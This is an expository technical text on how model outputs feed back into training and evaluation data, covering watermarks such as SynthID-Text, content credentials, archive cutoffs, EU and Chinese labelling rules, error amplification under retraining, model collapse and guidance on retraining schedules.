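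*Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction* (Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues, 2011) describes a method for keeping Google's translations out of the training data for its translation system, which could otherwise relearn its own mistakes. The team had collected web pages that existed in two languages, then searched their source code for plug-ins that publish automatic translations. In the three worst-affected language pairs, such plug-ins had produced 50.6% of the data for Tagalog–English, 44.5% for Hindi–English and 41.9% for Galician–English. The search would have missed any translation that someone had pasted in by hand.

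The team's remedy was a watermark, a statistical signal that a developer places in a model's output in order to recognise the output later. It works as follows:

1. The system produces 100 candidate translations of a sentence.
2. A secret hash function turns each candidate into a string of ones and zeros. The string looks random, but the same words always give the same string.
3. The system weighs each candidate's share of ones against its loss of quality, and publishes the best compromise.
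4. To test a document later, Google hashes its sentences again and counts the ones.

Text from any other source should contain about 50% ones. If a document yields *n* bits, of which *x* are ones, the probability that chance alone would produce at least *x* ones is:

*p* = Σ *n*! / [*i*! (*n* − *i*)!] × (1/2)*ⁿ*, summed from *i* = *x* to *n*

This is a binomial test. The team treated a document as Google's own if *p* was below 5%, so they expected to flag about 5% of other text by mistake.

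If the function hashes whole sentences, changing one word scrambles all the bits for that sentence, so the team also tried hashing every run of three to five words. An edit then affects only the runs that contain the changed word. Including single words caused too many false alarms, because a few common words supply a large share of the bits in any document.

The team accepted a loss of 0.2 points in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. The French system scored 26.45 without the watermark. With that loss, hashing whole sentences identified 85% of the watermarked French text and over 90% of the Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. Hashing runs of words, which is meant to protect the watermark against editing, lowered the French figure to 77%. Its false-positive rate was between 3.5% and 7.5%, depending on the language, though the paper gives two figures for French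 (4.7% and 7.5%). The paper doesn't test this protection on edited translations.

### How much text the test needs

Suppose a watermark raises the expected share of ones from 50% to 55%. A long document yields 1,000 bits, and 550 are ones. An unwatermarked document of that length would have at least 550 ones only about 0.09% of the time. A short document yields 50 bits, and 28 are ones. That share is slightly higher, at 56%, but an unwatermarked document of that length would have at least 28 ones about 24% of the time. With this watermark, a document needs about 270 bits to have an even chance of passing the 5% significance threshold, and about 620 bits to have an 80% chance.

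Editing weakens the watermark's signal. If someone rewrites half of the long document, its share of ones falls to about 52.5%. Chance would produce 525 or more ones about 6% of the time, so the test no longer detects the watermark. With half the excess of ones, the test needs four times as much text.

Someone who scans a large collection also needs a stricter threshold. A 5% threshold would produce 50,000 false alarms in a million human-written documents. A 0.1% threshold would cut that to 1,000, but a watermarked document would then need about 950 bits for an even chance of detection.

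### SynthID-Text

Google has used a watermark called SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024, and Anthropic adopted a version of it for Claude in August 2026. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, explain the method and test the open-source version. A language model normally writes by drawing one token at a time (a word or part of a word) from a list of possibilities with different probabilities. SynthID-Text changes the draw:

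1. Draw several candidate tokens, using the model's normal probabilities.
2. Use a secret key and the preceding tokens to give each candidate a value that looks random.
3. Run a knockout tournament in which the candidate with the higher value advances, and write the winner.
4. To test a text later, recompute the values with the same key and average them. A high average suggests that the model wrote the text.

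Suppose the model considers "overcast" and "grey" equally likely as the next word. Each word has a value of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the tournament has two entrants. Half the time, both entrants are the same word, and the winner has a 50% chance of having a value of 1. When the entrants are different words, the winner's value is 1 unless both have a 0, so the chance is 75%. Overall, 62.5% of such choices have a value of 1, and about 43 of them would give the 5% test an even chance of detecting the watermark. If the model instead gives one word a probability of 99%, the share of choices with a value of 1 drops to about 50.5%, and the test would need around 28,000 choices for the same chance of detection.

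Watermarks are weak in factual text and code because the model often has little choice about which word comes next. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can come next. Watermarks are also weak in text the model has proofread, because it chooses only the few words it corrects.

The watermark reduces quality only slightly. Nemecek and colleagues found that it changed prose no more than a different random seed did. On programming problems, one of their two models gave correct answers 3.1 percentage points less often with the watermark, and the other showed no measurable loss.

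#### How often the detector finds it

The same researchers had the two models answer 500 open-ended questions, and set the detector to flag 1% of the answers without a watermark. It flagged 39% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 56–59% of those of 400 tokens. On code, it was barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.55 for one model and 0.57 for the other. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical with and without the watermark.

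Other tests of the open-source version give very different results. *ByteMark* (2026) reports an AUROC above 0.95 even after 15% of the words were randomly deleted or 15% more tokens were inserted, while Nemecek and colleagues got only about 0.8 on unedited prose. The models in *ByteMark* continued passages of web text, which probably gave them more freedom in word choice than answering questions did. *ByteMark* also warns that a high AUROC after editing doesn't guarantee a high detection rate at a threshold chosen for unedited text.

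Rewriting a text weakens its watermark, even when the publisher isn't trying to hide anything. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), the detector found the watermark in only about 20% of texts before paraphrasing, and paraphrasing removed it from 58 of the 59 texts where it had been found. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) argues that, for an earlier type of watermark, if a paraphrase keeps even a slight trace, a detector will find it given enough text. Both could be right, but few web pages may be long enough for such a trace to be detected.

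None of these tests used Gemini or Claude, whose exact settings are secret, and outsiders have had little chance to check them. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) reports that Google's deployed detectors gave a yes-or-no answer without a score. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, points out that most people cannot test a text for Claude's watermark. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, its detector is in private preview, but independent researchers and educational organisations can apply for access.

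An evaluator who gets access to a watermark detector should first measure its errors, as with any detector, using pages from before the watermark existed and edited samples of the model's own output.

#### What a found or missing watermark proves

A watermark shows that a model probably chose some of the words. If Claude translates an article that a person wrote, the translation carries the watermark even though the facts and arguments are the person's. Someone testing a translation system should exclude that page because it is machine output, but someone testing whether a model can identify an article's topic may still be able to use it.

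Failing to detect a watermark is much weaker evidence of a page's origin than detecting one. Suppose 350 of 1,000 pages are machine-written, all with the same watermark, and the detector catches 59% of them and flags 1% of human-written pages. It flags about 213 pages, of which 97% are machine-written. But 18% of the pages it doesn't flag are also machine-written. If only half of the machine-written pages carry this watermark, that figure rises to 28%.

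Watermark coverage may be even lower for text already on the web. Claude's output had no watermark before August 2026, and Nemecek and colleagues note that OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but decided not to release it. Anthropic has since added watermarks to many older models, but for six of them the watermark may be unreliable if the user changes certain settings that control how the model picks words.

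### Signed content credentials

A content credential is a signed note in a file's metadata that records where the file came from. It follows an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which camera makers and photo-editing software also use. When Claude creates a supported file, such as a PNG image, it attaches a note recording that Claude made or processed the file. The signature lets readers check who issued the note and whether anyone has altered it. Any program that supports the standard can check a credential without the secret key needed to read a watermark.

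The credential is attached to the file as metadata, so it survives if someone copies the file intact, but converting the file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can remove it. Text copied from a document into a web page loses the credential, because plain text can't carry metadata. The software that makes a file therefore has to add the credential, and every site or program that later handles the file has to preserve it. A missing credential doesn't show whether a model was involved.

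Credentials are more useful for images, but they may not cover an image's tag, which can be the contaminated part. In the photo-tagging example from Taori and Hashimoto, a real photo of a doctor ends up in the data with the machine-made tag "nurse". A camera credential could correctly confirm that the photo is real, but it wouldn't show that a model wrote the tag.

### Archives from before late 2022

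A model can't have influenced a page that an archive saved before the model existed. For English prose, ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is a convenient cutoff. Visokay and colleagues ran a commercial detector on older pages, and it found almost no machine-generated text.

Checking archived copies needs no help from AI companies, but it works only if someone saved the page at the time. The evaluator should use the date the archive made its copy, since a site can rewrite an old article without changing the date at the top. Archives miss many pages, so the lack of an early copy is not evidence of who wrote a page.

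An old archive can still contain machine text. Google's figures for Tagalog, Hindi and Galician are from 2011, so an archive from 2021 would be a poor source of human translations in those languages. The cutoff date should depend on what the evaluated model does. For a translation system, the archive needs to predate the system's first public version, or the evaluator needs other evidence that people wrote the translations.

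Old pages also don't cover recent events, and newer models may have trained on those pages and remember the answers. Scoring models on both archived and recent text is therefore worthwhile. If the same model wins on both, machine text in the recent set is less likely to have decided the result. If the rankings differ, the reason could be contamination, real changes in how people write or a model's memory of the archive, and you can't tell which from the scores alone.

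| Evidence | Who must cooperate | What survives copying and editing | What its absence proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | The model's developer, who must add it and provide a detector | Copying and some light editing, but usually not paraphrasing or translation | Little, especially for short text, code or text from before August 2026 |
| Content credential | The software that makes the file and everyone who handles it later | Copying the intact file, but often not conversion, and never copying out the text | Nothing |
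| Dated archive | An archive that saved the page at the time | The saved copy, whatever happens to the original | Nothing |

### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as artificial, as far as technically feasible. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted that July, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026, according to the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Both dates have passed, so the duty now covers old and new systems. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, notes that breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but that older published content does not need to be labelled retroactively.

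The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) turns this duty into specific measures. Companies that sign it must add an invisible watermark to free-form text longer than 200 tokens, and digitally signed metadata to files that can hold it. In Nemecek and colleagues' test, the detector missed 61% of 200-token watermarked passages, so many of the shortest texts that the code covers could go undetected.

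Signatories must also provide a detector, but they may restrict text detection to verified experts with a legitimate need, because the results can be misleading. The code lists independent researchers and educational organisations among these experts, so an evaluator at a university has a good case for access.

According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission accepts the code as a way to demonstrate compliance. Under the July regulation, however, such codes have limited legal effect and don't create a presumption that a signatory complies, so a company's signature doesn't prove that its watermark works.

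Each company can use its own watermark and key, so checking a text may require many detectors, which adds work and raises the chance of a false flag. If an evaluator ran 20 companies' detectors on every text, and each wrongly flagged 1% of human text independently, about 18% of human text would receive at least one false flag. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared service. This should save evaluators from running each detector separately, but they will still need to know the combined result's error rate.

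The AI Act also requires some visible labels, but few web pages will need them. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the rule for text generally covers only publications that inform the public about certain matters of public interest, and no label is necessary if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. An unlabelled article in a European newspaper may therefore be legal even if a machine wrote it.

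China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, rely more on visible labels. Services that generate text in a chat or imitate human writing generally have to display a notice with the text, and generated files need a label in their metadata. Platforms have to check the metadata and tell readers whether content is confirmed, possible or suspected AI output. An evaluator should keep these categories separate, because a platform can label content "suspected" based on its own detection. Users may ask for a copy without the visible label, and the provider then has to keep a record for at least six months.

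Neither set of rules gives an evaluator complete coverage. Someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer controls how the model picks each word and can leave out the watermark. Visible notices are also easy to lose when people copy a passage.

### Using provenance in an evaluation

Provenance is most useful for removing known model output from a test set. A company evaluating its own model is in the best position to do this because it holds the key to its watermark. It may also have stored the model's output, which is an optional measure under the EU code. Searching the test data for exact matches with this output can find short copied passages that a watermark test would miss, but storing the output creates a risk to users' privacy.

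Removing machine text can change the mix of subjects. Suppose a pool of 1,000 pages is half product descriptions and half news, and the evaluator removes 300 product pages and 50 news pages as machine-written. Product descriptions now make up only 31% of the remaining pages. Counting each remaining product page as 2.5 pages and each news page as 1.11 restores the original balance. The result will still be wrong if people now write their own descriptions mainly for unusual products, such as expensive or handmade goods.

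An evaluator can also estimate how much the remaining machine text inflates a score. In the earlier example with 1,000 pages, 97% of flagged pages and 18% of unflagged pages were machine-written. Suppose a model matches 69.1% of the words in headlines from the flagged pages and 45.4% in headlines from the unflagged pages. The machine share differs by 79 points and the score by 23.7, so each point of machine share adds about 0.3 points to the score. Subtracting 18 × 0.3 from 45.4 gives an estimated score of 40% on human-written headlines. This assumes that flagged and unflagged pages are otherwise similar, which they may not be, since short and heavily edited texts are more likely to escape detection.

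Even perfect provenance records could not show what people would have written, clicked or chosen without the model. Suppose a journalist reads a chatbot's summary of a report, then writes an article in her own words. The article would carry no watermark, but it may leave out an important finding because the summary did. If another journalist asks a chatbot to polish a finished article, that article could carry a watermark even though its conclusions would have been the same without the chatbot.

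An exposure log has the same limit, as in the search box example. A click contains no text to watermark, and a signed hospital record can establish that a patient stayed well but not whether the model's warning was the reason.

For published text, the closest equivalent to a holdback group is new work by people without access to the model. An evaluator who needs reference headlines could randomly split a group of editors in two, give both halves the same articles, and let only one half use the chatbot. The difference between the two sets of headlines would measure the chatbot's influence, and the unaided headlines would serve as an independent test set. A few hundred unaided headlines are a better basis for choosing between models than a much larger collection of web pages on which a detector found no watermark.

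## How fast the error grows when the model is retrained

Feedback does more damage when a team trains the next model on the affected data. The new model learns some of the old one's mistakes, its output enters the next batch of data, and the process repeats. Whether the error levels off depends mostly on how much of each new batch is copied from the model's output, and how fast it grows depends on whether the team keeps its older data.

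### What copied labels do to accuracy

Suppose a model gives the right answer in 80% of cases. A share *s* of the new labels copy the model, perhaps because annotators approved its suggestions, and people produced the other labels correctly on their own. The model agrees with all the copied labels and 80% of the others:

measured accuracy = *s* + 0.8(1 − *s*)

If 30% of the new labels are copies of the model's output, measured accuracy is 86%. The model mislabelled a fifth of those cases, so 6% of all the new labels are wrong.

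If the team retrains on the latest batch alone, 30% of its training labels are copies in every round. If it instead pools the latest batch with all the earlier ones, copies make up 15% of the labels after one round, 20% after two and 22.5% after three, assuming the batches are equal in size and the first is clean.

We can estimate the effect on accuracy by assuming that each model's error rate is 20%, the rate with clean labels, plus one percentage point for every percentage point of wrong labels in its training data. This would be too pessimistic for random labelling mistakes, which tend to cancel out, but copied mistakes follow a pattern that the next model can learn.

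| Rounds of retraining | Copied labels, latest batch only | True error rate | Copied labels, all batches pooled | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 26.0% | 15% | 23.0% |
| 2 | 30% | 27.8% | 20% | 24.3% |
| 3 | 30% | 28.3% | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| Eventually | 30% | 28.6% | 30% | 28.6% |

Both error rates approach 20% / (1 − 0.3), or 28.6%. Pooling slows the growth but doesn't change the limit, because every new batch still contains 30% copies.

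The contaminated metric would not show the decline. The final model can disagree only with the 70% of new labels that people wrote unaided, so its measured error rate is 0.7 × 28.6%, or 20%. An evaluator would therefore report 80% accuracy, which matches the first model's true accuracy, but the final model's true accuracy is about 71%.

### Clinical models that learn from their own false alarms

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this process with intensive-care records and models that predicted whether a patient would die. A false alarm can come true if doctors respond by withdrawing treatment, but a wrong prediction of survival doesn't change the outcome, because the patient is treated and dies anyway. The simulation therefore changed labels only after false alarms.

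Adam and colleagues used records of about 31,000 patients from one hospital between 1996 and 2019, roughly 10% of whom died. They set each model's threshold so that it initially flagged 20% of the survivors. If doctors followed every prediction, these false alarms would cause 18% of all patients to be recorded as deaths even though they survived. The recorded death rate would then be 28% instead of 10%, and almost two-thirds of the recorded deaths would be the model's mistakes.

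In one experiment, researchers updated a logistic regression model 50 times and tested it on patients whose labels it had not influenced. Its false-positive rate kept rising, but its AUROC stayed about the same. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, and the updates made this model predict death more often without changing the ranking much. To notice the error, an evaluator would have had to check the false-positive rate at the threshold doctors were using.

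The choice of training data strongly affected how fast false positives rose. Refitting on all the data collected so far slowed the rise, while refitting on only the previous year's data was among the worst methods. In another comparison, a model trained on records from 1996–97 and never updated outperformed one updated every year with feedback. With clean labels, yearly updating was much better than never updating, so someone relying on a test without feedback would have chosen the wrong policy.

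These results assume that doctors always follow the model and that every false alarm causes a death, which the researchers describe as a worst case. The errors usually grew more slowly when the simulated doctors followed only some predictions. In another simulation, described by HealthDay (2023), which used 130,000 intensive-care admissions, retraining also did harm. It lowered a mortality model's specificity by 9–39%, and no updating method worked well in every situation.

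In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), the same team later warned that a model may eventually predict its own outputs instead of the outcomes of interest, a process they call error amplification. They found that a lower initial false-positive rate slows this process. On the hospital data, the threshold with the best initial F1 score had a false-positive rate of 19%. A threshold with a rate of 9% performed slightly worse at first but better on average after a few years of updates.

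To clean the labels afterwards, the researchers tried three ways of identifying the wrong ones, but on credit data none did better than chance. It worked best to discard every new case the model had predicted as positive, because those were the only cases it could have corrupted. That requires a record of what the model predicted at the time.

### When bias levels off

Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit of the same form as the 28.6% above. In their setting, a developer adds *m* human-labelled and *k* model-labelled examples to the existing data at every round, then retrains. They track a statistic such as the share of photos tagged "nurse". Let δ be the largest gap that training can create between this statistic in the training data and in the model's output. Then, however many rounds follow:

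total bias ≤ δ × (*m* + *k*) / *m*

The bound is 2δ if the model labels half of the new examples and 5δ if it labels 80%. This assumes that δ doesn't grow with the dataset.

A model with a small δ can be less accurate than one with a large δ. In the earlier example with indistinguishable photos, two-thirds of them labelled "nurse", the most accurate classifier tags every photo "nurse". Its accuracy is 67% and its δ is 33 points. A model that picks "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time keeps the proportion stable, but its accuracy is only 56%. A developer may therefore have to accept less accurate tags to make the future dataset less biased.

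The researchers tested the bound in three experiments. The image classification experiment started with 50,000 pictures, half of them of dogs, and added 5,000 per round. After about 90 rounds, the share of pictures that the model classified as dogs had risen by 0.3 percentage points when it labelled half of the new pictures and by 0.8 points when it labelled 80%. Accuracy also improved, by 2.4% in the first case and 1.6% in the second, because the dataset had grown tenfold. Retraining was probably worthwhile here despite the feedback.

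The results were much worse for a model that described activities in photos. In the categories examined, 70% of the people in the original data were labelled female, but the first model labelled 90% female. With a δ of 20 points, the bound exceeds 100% even if people label half of the new photos, so it is uninformative. After 16 rounds, the model labelled 95% of people female when it had produced half of the new labels, and 97% when it had produced 80% of them.

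The third experiment used GPT-2, a small language model, to complete sentences. When the model chose at random from the likely words, the average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6. When it searched for the most probable completion, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which exceeded the estimated bound. The average for the human-written text was 0.1. Deliberately overfitting the model reduced the final average from 5.7 to 0.8, but the text became less coherent and the model repeated more of its training data.

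Real feedback may behave differently, because people choose which outputs to publish and the share of machine-made data can rise over time. A developer can still measure the first model's gap with little effort before release. If that gap is large, retraining on the model's own labels is risky.

### Whether recommenders make people more alike

Repeatedly retraining a recommender may narrow what people choose. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. At each step, ten new items appeared and each user chose one item. The paper compared four common types of recommender with one that recommended items at random and an "ideal" one that knew every user's true preferences.

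In one version, the recommenders were trained once, after 50 steps, and observed for the next 50. In the other, they were trained after 10 steps and retrained at each of the remaining 90. Each user was paired with the most similar other user, and the overlap in their choices was measured. If two users have each chosen 50 items, 10 of them in common, the overlap is 10 out of 90 distinct items, or 11%.

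After a single training, the overlap rose slightly above its level under the ideal recommender and then returned to it. With repeated retraining, it stayed above that level for every recommender except the random one, with no corresponding gain in the value users got from their choices. Users who got less value generally had more overlap with their partners. The paper shows the sizes of these effects only in graphs.

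The finding depends heavily on the choice between two reasonable ways of pairing users. Chaney and colleagues paired users by each recommender's own estimate of their similarity, which changed whenever the recommender retrained. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, repeated the simulation 400 times and also paired users by their true preferences. This one-line code change reversed the conclusion for two of the recommenders, which now made users less alike than the ideal recommender did.

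Other simulations also give conflicting results. Winecoff and colleagues point to one in which recommendations kept each person's choices from narrowing over time but made different people's choices more alike. An evaluator should therefore decide in advance whether to measure variety within each person's choices or between people, and compare it with a holdback group. These simulations are better at showing what could happen than at predicting how quickly a real site will change.

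### When retraining settles down

The theory of performative prediction gives a condition under which repeated retraining converges. It uses three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity, is how far the data can shift when the model's settings change by one unit.
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best settings.
- β measures how strongly changes in the data or settings can change the slope of the loss.

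Kehrenberg and colleagues give the condition for convergence as ε < γ/β, which means the data must respond weakly enough to the model that each round of retraining needs a smaller correction than the last. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that convergence is then exponentially fast, but that retraining can diverge if εβ/γ > 1.

Suppose a lender forecasts the average default rate and charges more interest when the forecast is higher. The default rate would be 10% with a forecast of zero, and each extra point in the forecast adds half a point to the default rate. If the loss is squared error, γ and β are equal, so retraining converges if ε is less than 1, and here ε is 0.5. A first forecast of 10% produces a default rate of 15%, and a new forecast of 15% produces 17.5%. The forecasts approach 20%, and the remaining gap halves with each retraining.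 If each extra point in the forecast added 1.2 points instead, the forecasts would keep rising until something else stopped them.

The final forecast of 20% is exactly right, but the default rate is twice what it would be if the forecast were zero. The lender's error measure does not reflect that harm.

#### Why a stable model can be the worst one

A stable model can also perform poorly on the loss it is trained to minimise. Suppose a site chooses a level of promotion θ, from 0 to 1, for a type of programme, and audience interest becomes *z* = 0.75θ. The site's loss is θ²/2 − θ*z*, where θ²/2 is the cost of promotion and θ*z* is the benefit.

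If the site starts at θ = 1, interest is 0.75 and the loss is −0.25. Retraining sets promotion to 0.75, which would be the best level if interest stayed fixed. Interest then falls to 0.56, and the next retraining lowers promotion to 0.56. With further retraining, both approach zero, where the loss is 0, the highest in the range. Each update looked like an improvement on the data available at the time, but the loss would have been lower if the site had stayed at θ = 1.

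In this example, ε is 0.75 and both γ and β are 1, so the condition for convergence holds. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can be the worst possible one when ε is between half of γ/β and γ/β. The paper also cites a result that limits the distance between any stable model and the best one to an amount proportional to ε, so a stable model can't be far from the best one when feedback is weak.

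Modern neural networks rarely have a loss that curves upwards everywhere, so the guarantee usually doesn't apply to them. It can also fail when decisions depend on a threshold. In the earlier SPARRA example, follow-up lowered a patient's risk from 60% to 40%. If GPs offer follow-up only when the predicted risk is above 50%, retrained models can alternate between predicting 60% and 40% forever, and each prediction is wrong by 20 points when GPs use it. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) analyses this kind of oscillation.

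### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of rare cases and of variety in generative models trained repeatedly on model output. It can occur even with a simple bell curve. Start with a Gaussian distribution that has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and repeat these steps:

1. Draw 100 samples from the current distribution.
2. Estimate their mean and variance by maximum likelihood.
3. Use the estimates as the next distribution.

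Each round's estimated variance is on average 1% too low, because step 2 measures the spread around the samples' own mean, which is closer to them than the true mean is. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the original, or about 37%.

The average loss, measured by negative log-likelihood, depends on whose data the evaluator uses. If the variance is *V* and the mean hasn't moved, then:

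loss on its own data = ½ ln(2π*V*) + ½

loss on the original data = ½ ln(2π*V*) + 1/(2*V*)

Both losses start at 1.42. When *V* reaches 0.37, the loss on the model's own data has fallen to 0.92, while the loss on the original data has risen to about 1.78. A test set made of the model's output would show steady improvement throughout. Values more than 2 away from zero made up 4.6% of the original distribution, but make up only about 0.1% of the new one.

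Most runs end up worse than the average suggests, because the variance grows by chance in a few runs, which pulls the average up. After 100 rounds, the median variance is about 13% of its original value. Correcting the 1% bias keeps the expected variance at its original value, but the median still falls to about 36%. The main problem is that random errors accumulate when no original data remain to correct them.

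Adding even a little original data makes a large difference:

| Data used in each round | Expected variance after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| 100 samples from the model | 37% |
| 90 from the model and 10 new ones from the original distribution | 95% |
| 50 from the model and 50 new ones from the original distribution | 99% |
| The first 100 original samples, all earlier model samples and 100 new model samples | 98% |

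In the last row, original samples make up only about 1% of the pool by the end. The variance stays high because each new batch has less influence as the pool grows, so errors accumulate more and more slowly.

#### The dispute over realistic conditions

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) reported in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that indiscriminate training on model output causes irreversible defects and makes rare parts of the original data disappear. They found this in language models and two other kinds of generative model. In the fully synthetic version of this experiment, each model trains only on its predecessor's output, as in the earlier study of clinical notes.

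Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, call this an extreme setting. They cite theoretical results showing that mixing real data with synthetic data mitigates collapse in several classes of model, including linear models, Gaussian models and softmax classifiers. Other researchers have found that keeping all the earlier data prevents complete collapse in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. People who think collapse is unlikely in practice can reasonably point out that developers usually keep their old data and that people continue to write new text.

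Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, are more pessimistic. They accept that adding real data helps, but cite work in which even a small share of synthetic data caused collapse and larger models made it worse. Old data also contain nothing about recent events, and a team with a fixed computing budget can't train on an ever-growing pool. Machine text already makes up a large share of new web pages, so new human text may become harder to find.

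The two sides often define "collapse" differently. Wu and colleagues use it when a model performs much worse than it would if trained on the same amount of natural data. Others use it only when performance keeps getting worse until the model is useless. In the copied-label example, the error rate rises from 20% to 28.6% and stops. That could count as collapse under the first definition but not the second, although both sides would agree on the numbers.

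The replacement experiments are probably a poor guide to how fast large models trained on the web decline. They are more relevant to a company that fine-tunes a model every month on its own recent logs and discards the rest. Such a company could get close to the worst case without noticing, particularly if it also tests the model on those logs.

Wu and colleagues also show that access to some good data doesn't always prevent collapse. They represent models as a network in which each may learn from several others. In one example, a model learns from a stable source and from another model that trains only on its own output. The second model's errors keep growing and pass to the first, causing it to collapse. A team that buys synthetic data should therefore ask what its supplier's model trained on. The theory covers linear regression and a broad class of statistical estimators, so it may not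 describe a large language model exactly.

### Predicting the loss of rare cases

Rare cases can disappear while the totals still look normal. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained an image generator for six rounds on pictures of clothing (*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*). At the end, a classifier still labelled over a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Images from other categories had drifted across the classifier's boundary and were counted as bags in their place.

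Running long chains of retraining to find out when this will happen is expensive. The researchers' alternative relies mainly on single rounds:

1. Run a few short chains to collect examples of the model's output.
2. Train many separate models for one round each, on datasets with different numbers of rare examples, and record how often each model then produces rare cases.
3. Calculate the probability of each possible number of rare examples in the next training set, and combine this with the results of step 2.
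4. Repeat the calculation for as many rounds as needed.

The researchers tested the method on ten types of generative model, using 128 two-dimensional data points per round. A chain of retraining rounds counted as a failure if the most typical rare cases fell below half their original share after six rounds. In one test, the rare group made up 5% of the original data, 40 of the 128 points were new real data, and the researchers added random noise to the synthetic points. The method predicted that 25.6% of chains would fail, and 26.4% did.

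The average forecast error was between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points for nine of the ten types. It was 16.4 points for the other, a standard diffusion method called DDIM, because the model's output kept drifting in a way that single rounds didn't reveal but a check over several rounds did. The datasets were tiny compared with those for commercial models, so the forecasts would need new tests before being used at that scale. Even so, the bag example is a good reason to test for specific rare cases as well as count broad categories.

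### Choosing a retraining schedule

#### How often to retrain

The data a team keeps from earlier rounds may matter more than how often it retrains. Adam and colleagues (2022) divided the same amount of new data into either many small updates or a few large ones. The frequency of updates made no significant difference to the final model when they kept all the old data, but frequent updates did much more harm when they used a sliding window, which drops old data as new data arrive.

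A team should therefore keep its early, clean data and retrain when it has enough new independent data to show an improvement, rather than every month. If old data have become misleading, it can replace them with recent data from a holdback group. It should also keep a frozen copy of an earlier model and include it in every comparison. The 1996–97 hospital model would have performed best in such a comparison, and Pinterest got a similar warning when its retrained ranker did not outperform the one already in use.

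#### How much independent data to keep

When the model is retrained, feedback can multiply the original error by at most roughly 1/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of each new batch that copies the model. To limit the increase to about a quarter, no more than 20% of each batch should copy the model. If half of each batch does, the error could double.

The number of test cases needed to compare two models depends on how often exactly one of them is right. If that happens in 10% of cases and the team wants to detect a difference of 2 percentage points in accuracy, the earlier sample-size rule gives 7.85 × 0.1 / 0.02², or about 2,000 independent cases. Detecting a difference of 1 point takes four times as many.

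A random sample of 2,000 contains about 100 examples of a group that makes up 5% of cases. At 80% accuracy, the standard error for that group is 4 percentage points, so a serious decline could go unnoticed. The team should collect extra cases from important rare groups and weight them back to their normal share when calculating the overall score. In medicine, where withholding predictions can harm patients, the team may have to accept less precision.

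#### When to refresh the test set

A test set needs refreshing when the cases the model handles have changed, or when the team has used the set to choose between many models, because picking the model with the best score makes that model look better than it is. In the example above, with 2,000 cases, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 0.7 points. If a team tries ten candidates that are no better than the current model and their errors are independent, the one with the best score will appear about 1.1 points better on average.

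*BRIDGE* (2026) measured how often this kind of optimism leads to a bad decision. Across five datasets, 12.5–25.6% of the updates that a simple rule accepted brought no real improvement on new data. These mistakes came from selection and tuning, not from feedback, so they can happen even with perfectly clean labels. A team should use one independent test set to choose a candidate and another to decide whether to release it.

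If the team collects 500 independent labels a month, it can build a new test set of 2,000 every four months. The team should score the current model and the candidate on both the old and new sets at least once. Otherwise, if the new set is harder, the team may mistake the lower scores for a worse model.

Some teams refresh a test by adding cases that current models get wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe these dynamic benchmarks as an attempt to turn feedback into an advantage. Such benchmarks can help find weaknesses, but because the cases are chosen to be hard for the current model, a new model could look better just by making different mistakes. The team should report results on those cases separately from results on a random sample.

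#### Readings that should stop an update

| Reading | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The score rises on new logs but not on independent data | The new model has learned to copy the old one | Keep the current model |
| A frozen earlier model wins on recent independent data | Retraining has done more harm than good | Restore the earlier model and check the newer labels |
| AUROC is steady but false positives rise at the live threshold | Error amplification | Stop retraining on cases the model flagged |
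| Output becomes less varied, or performance on rare cases falls | Early model collapse | Add original data and reduce the share of model output |
| Predictions for similar cases rise and fall with alternate updates | People's responses to each model are changing the next one's labels | Randomise some predictions to measure their effect |

The thresholds should reflect the size of the test. With a standard error of 0.7 points, a drop of half a point on independent data isn't strong evidence of decline, but it isn't a reason to release the new model either. To track variety, Xie and Hu suggest monitoring the number of distinct word sequences and the entropy of the output. Entropy falls when a model uses a small set of words more often. Both measures can also change because users ask different questions, so the team should use the same prompts each time.

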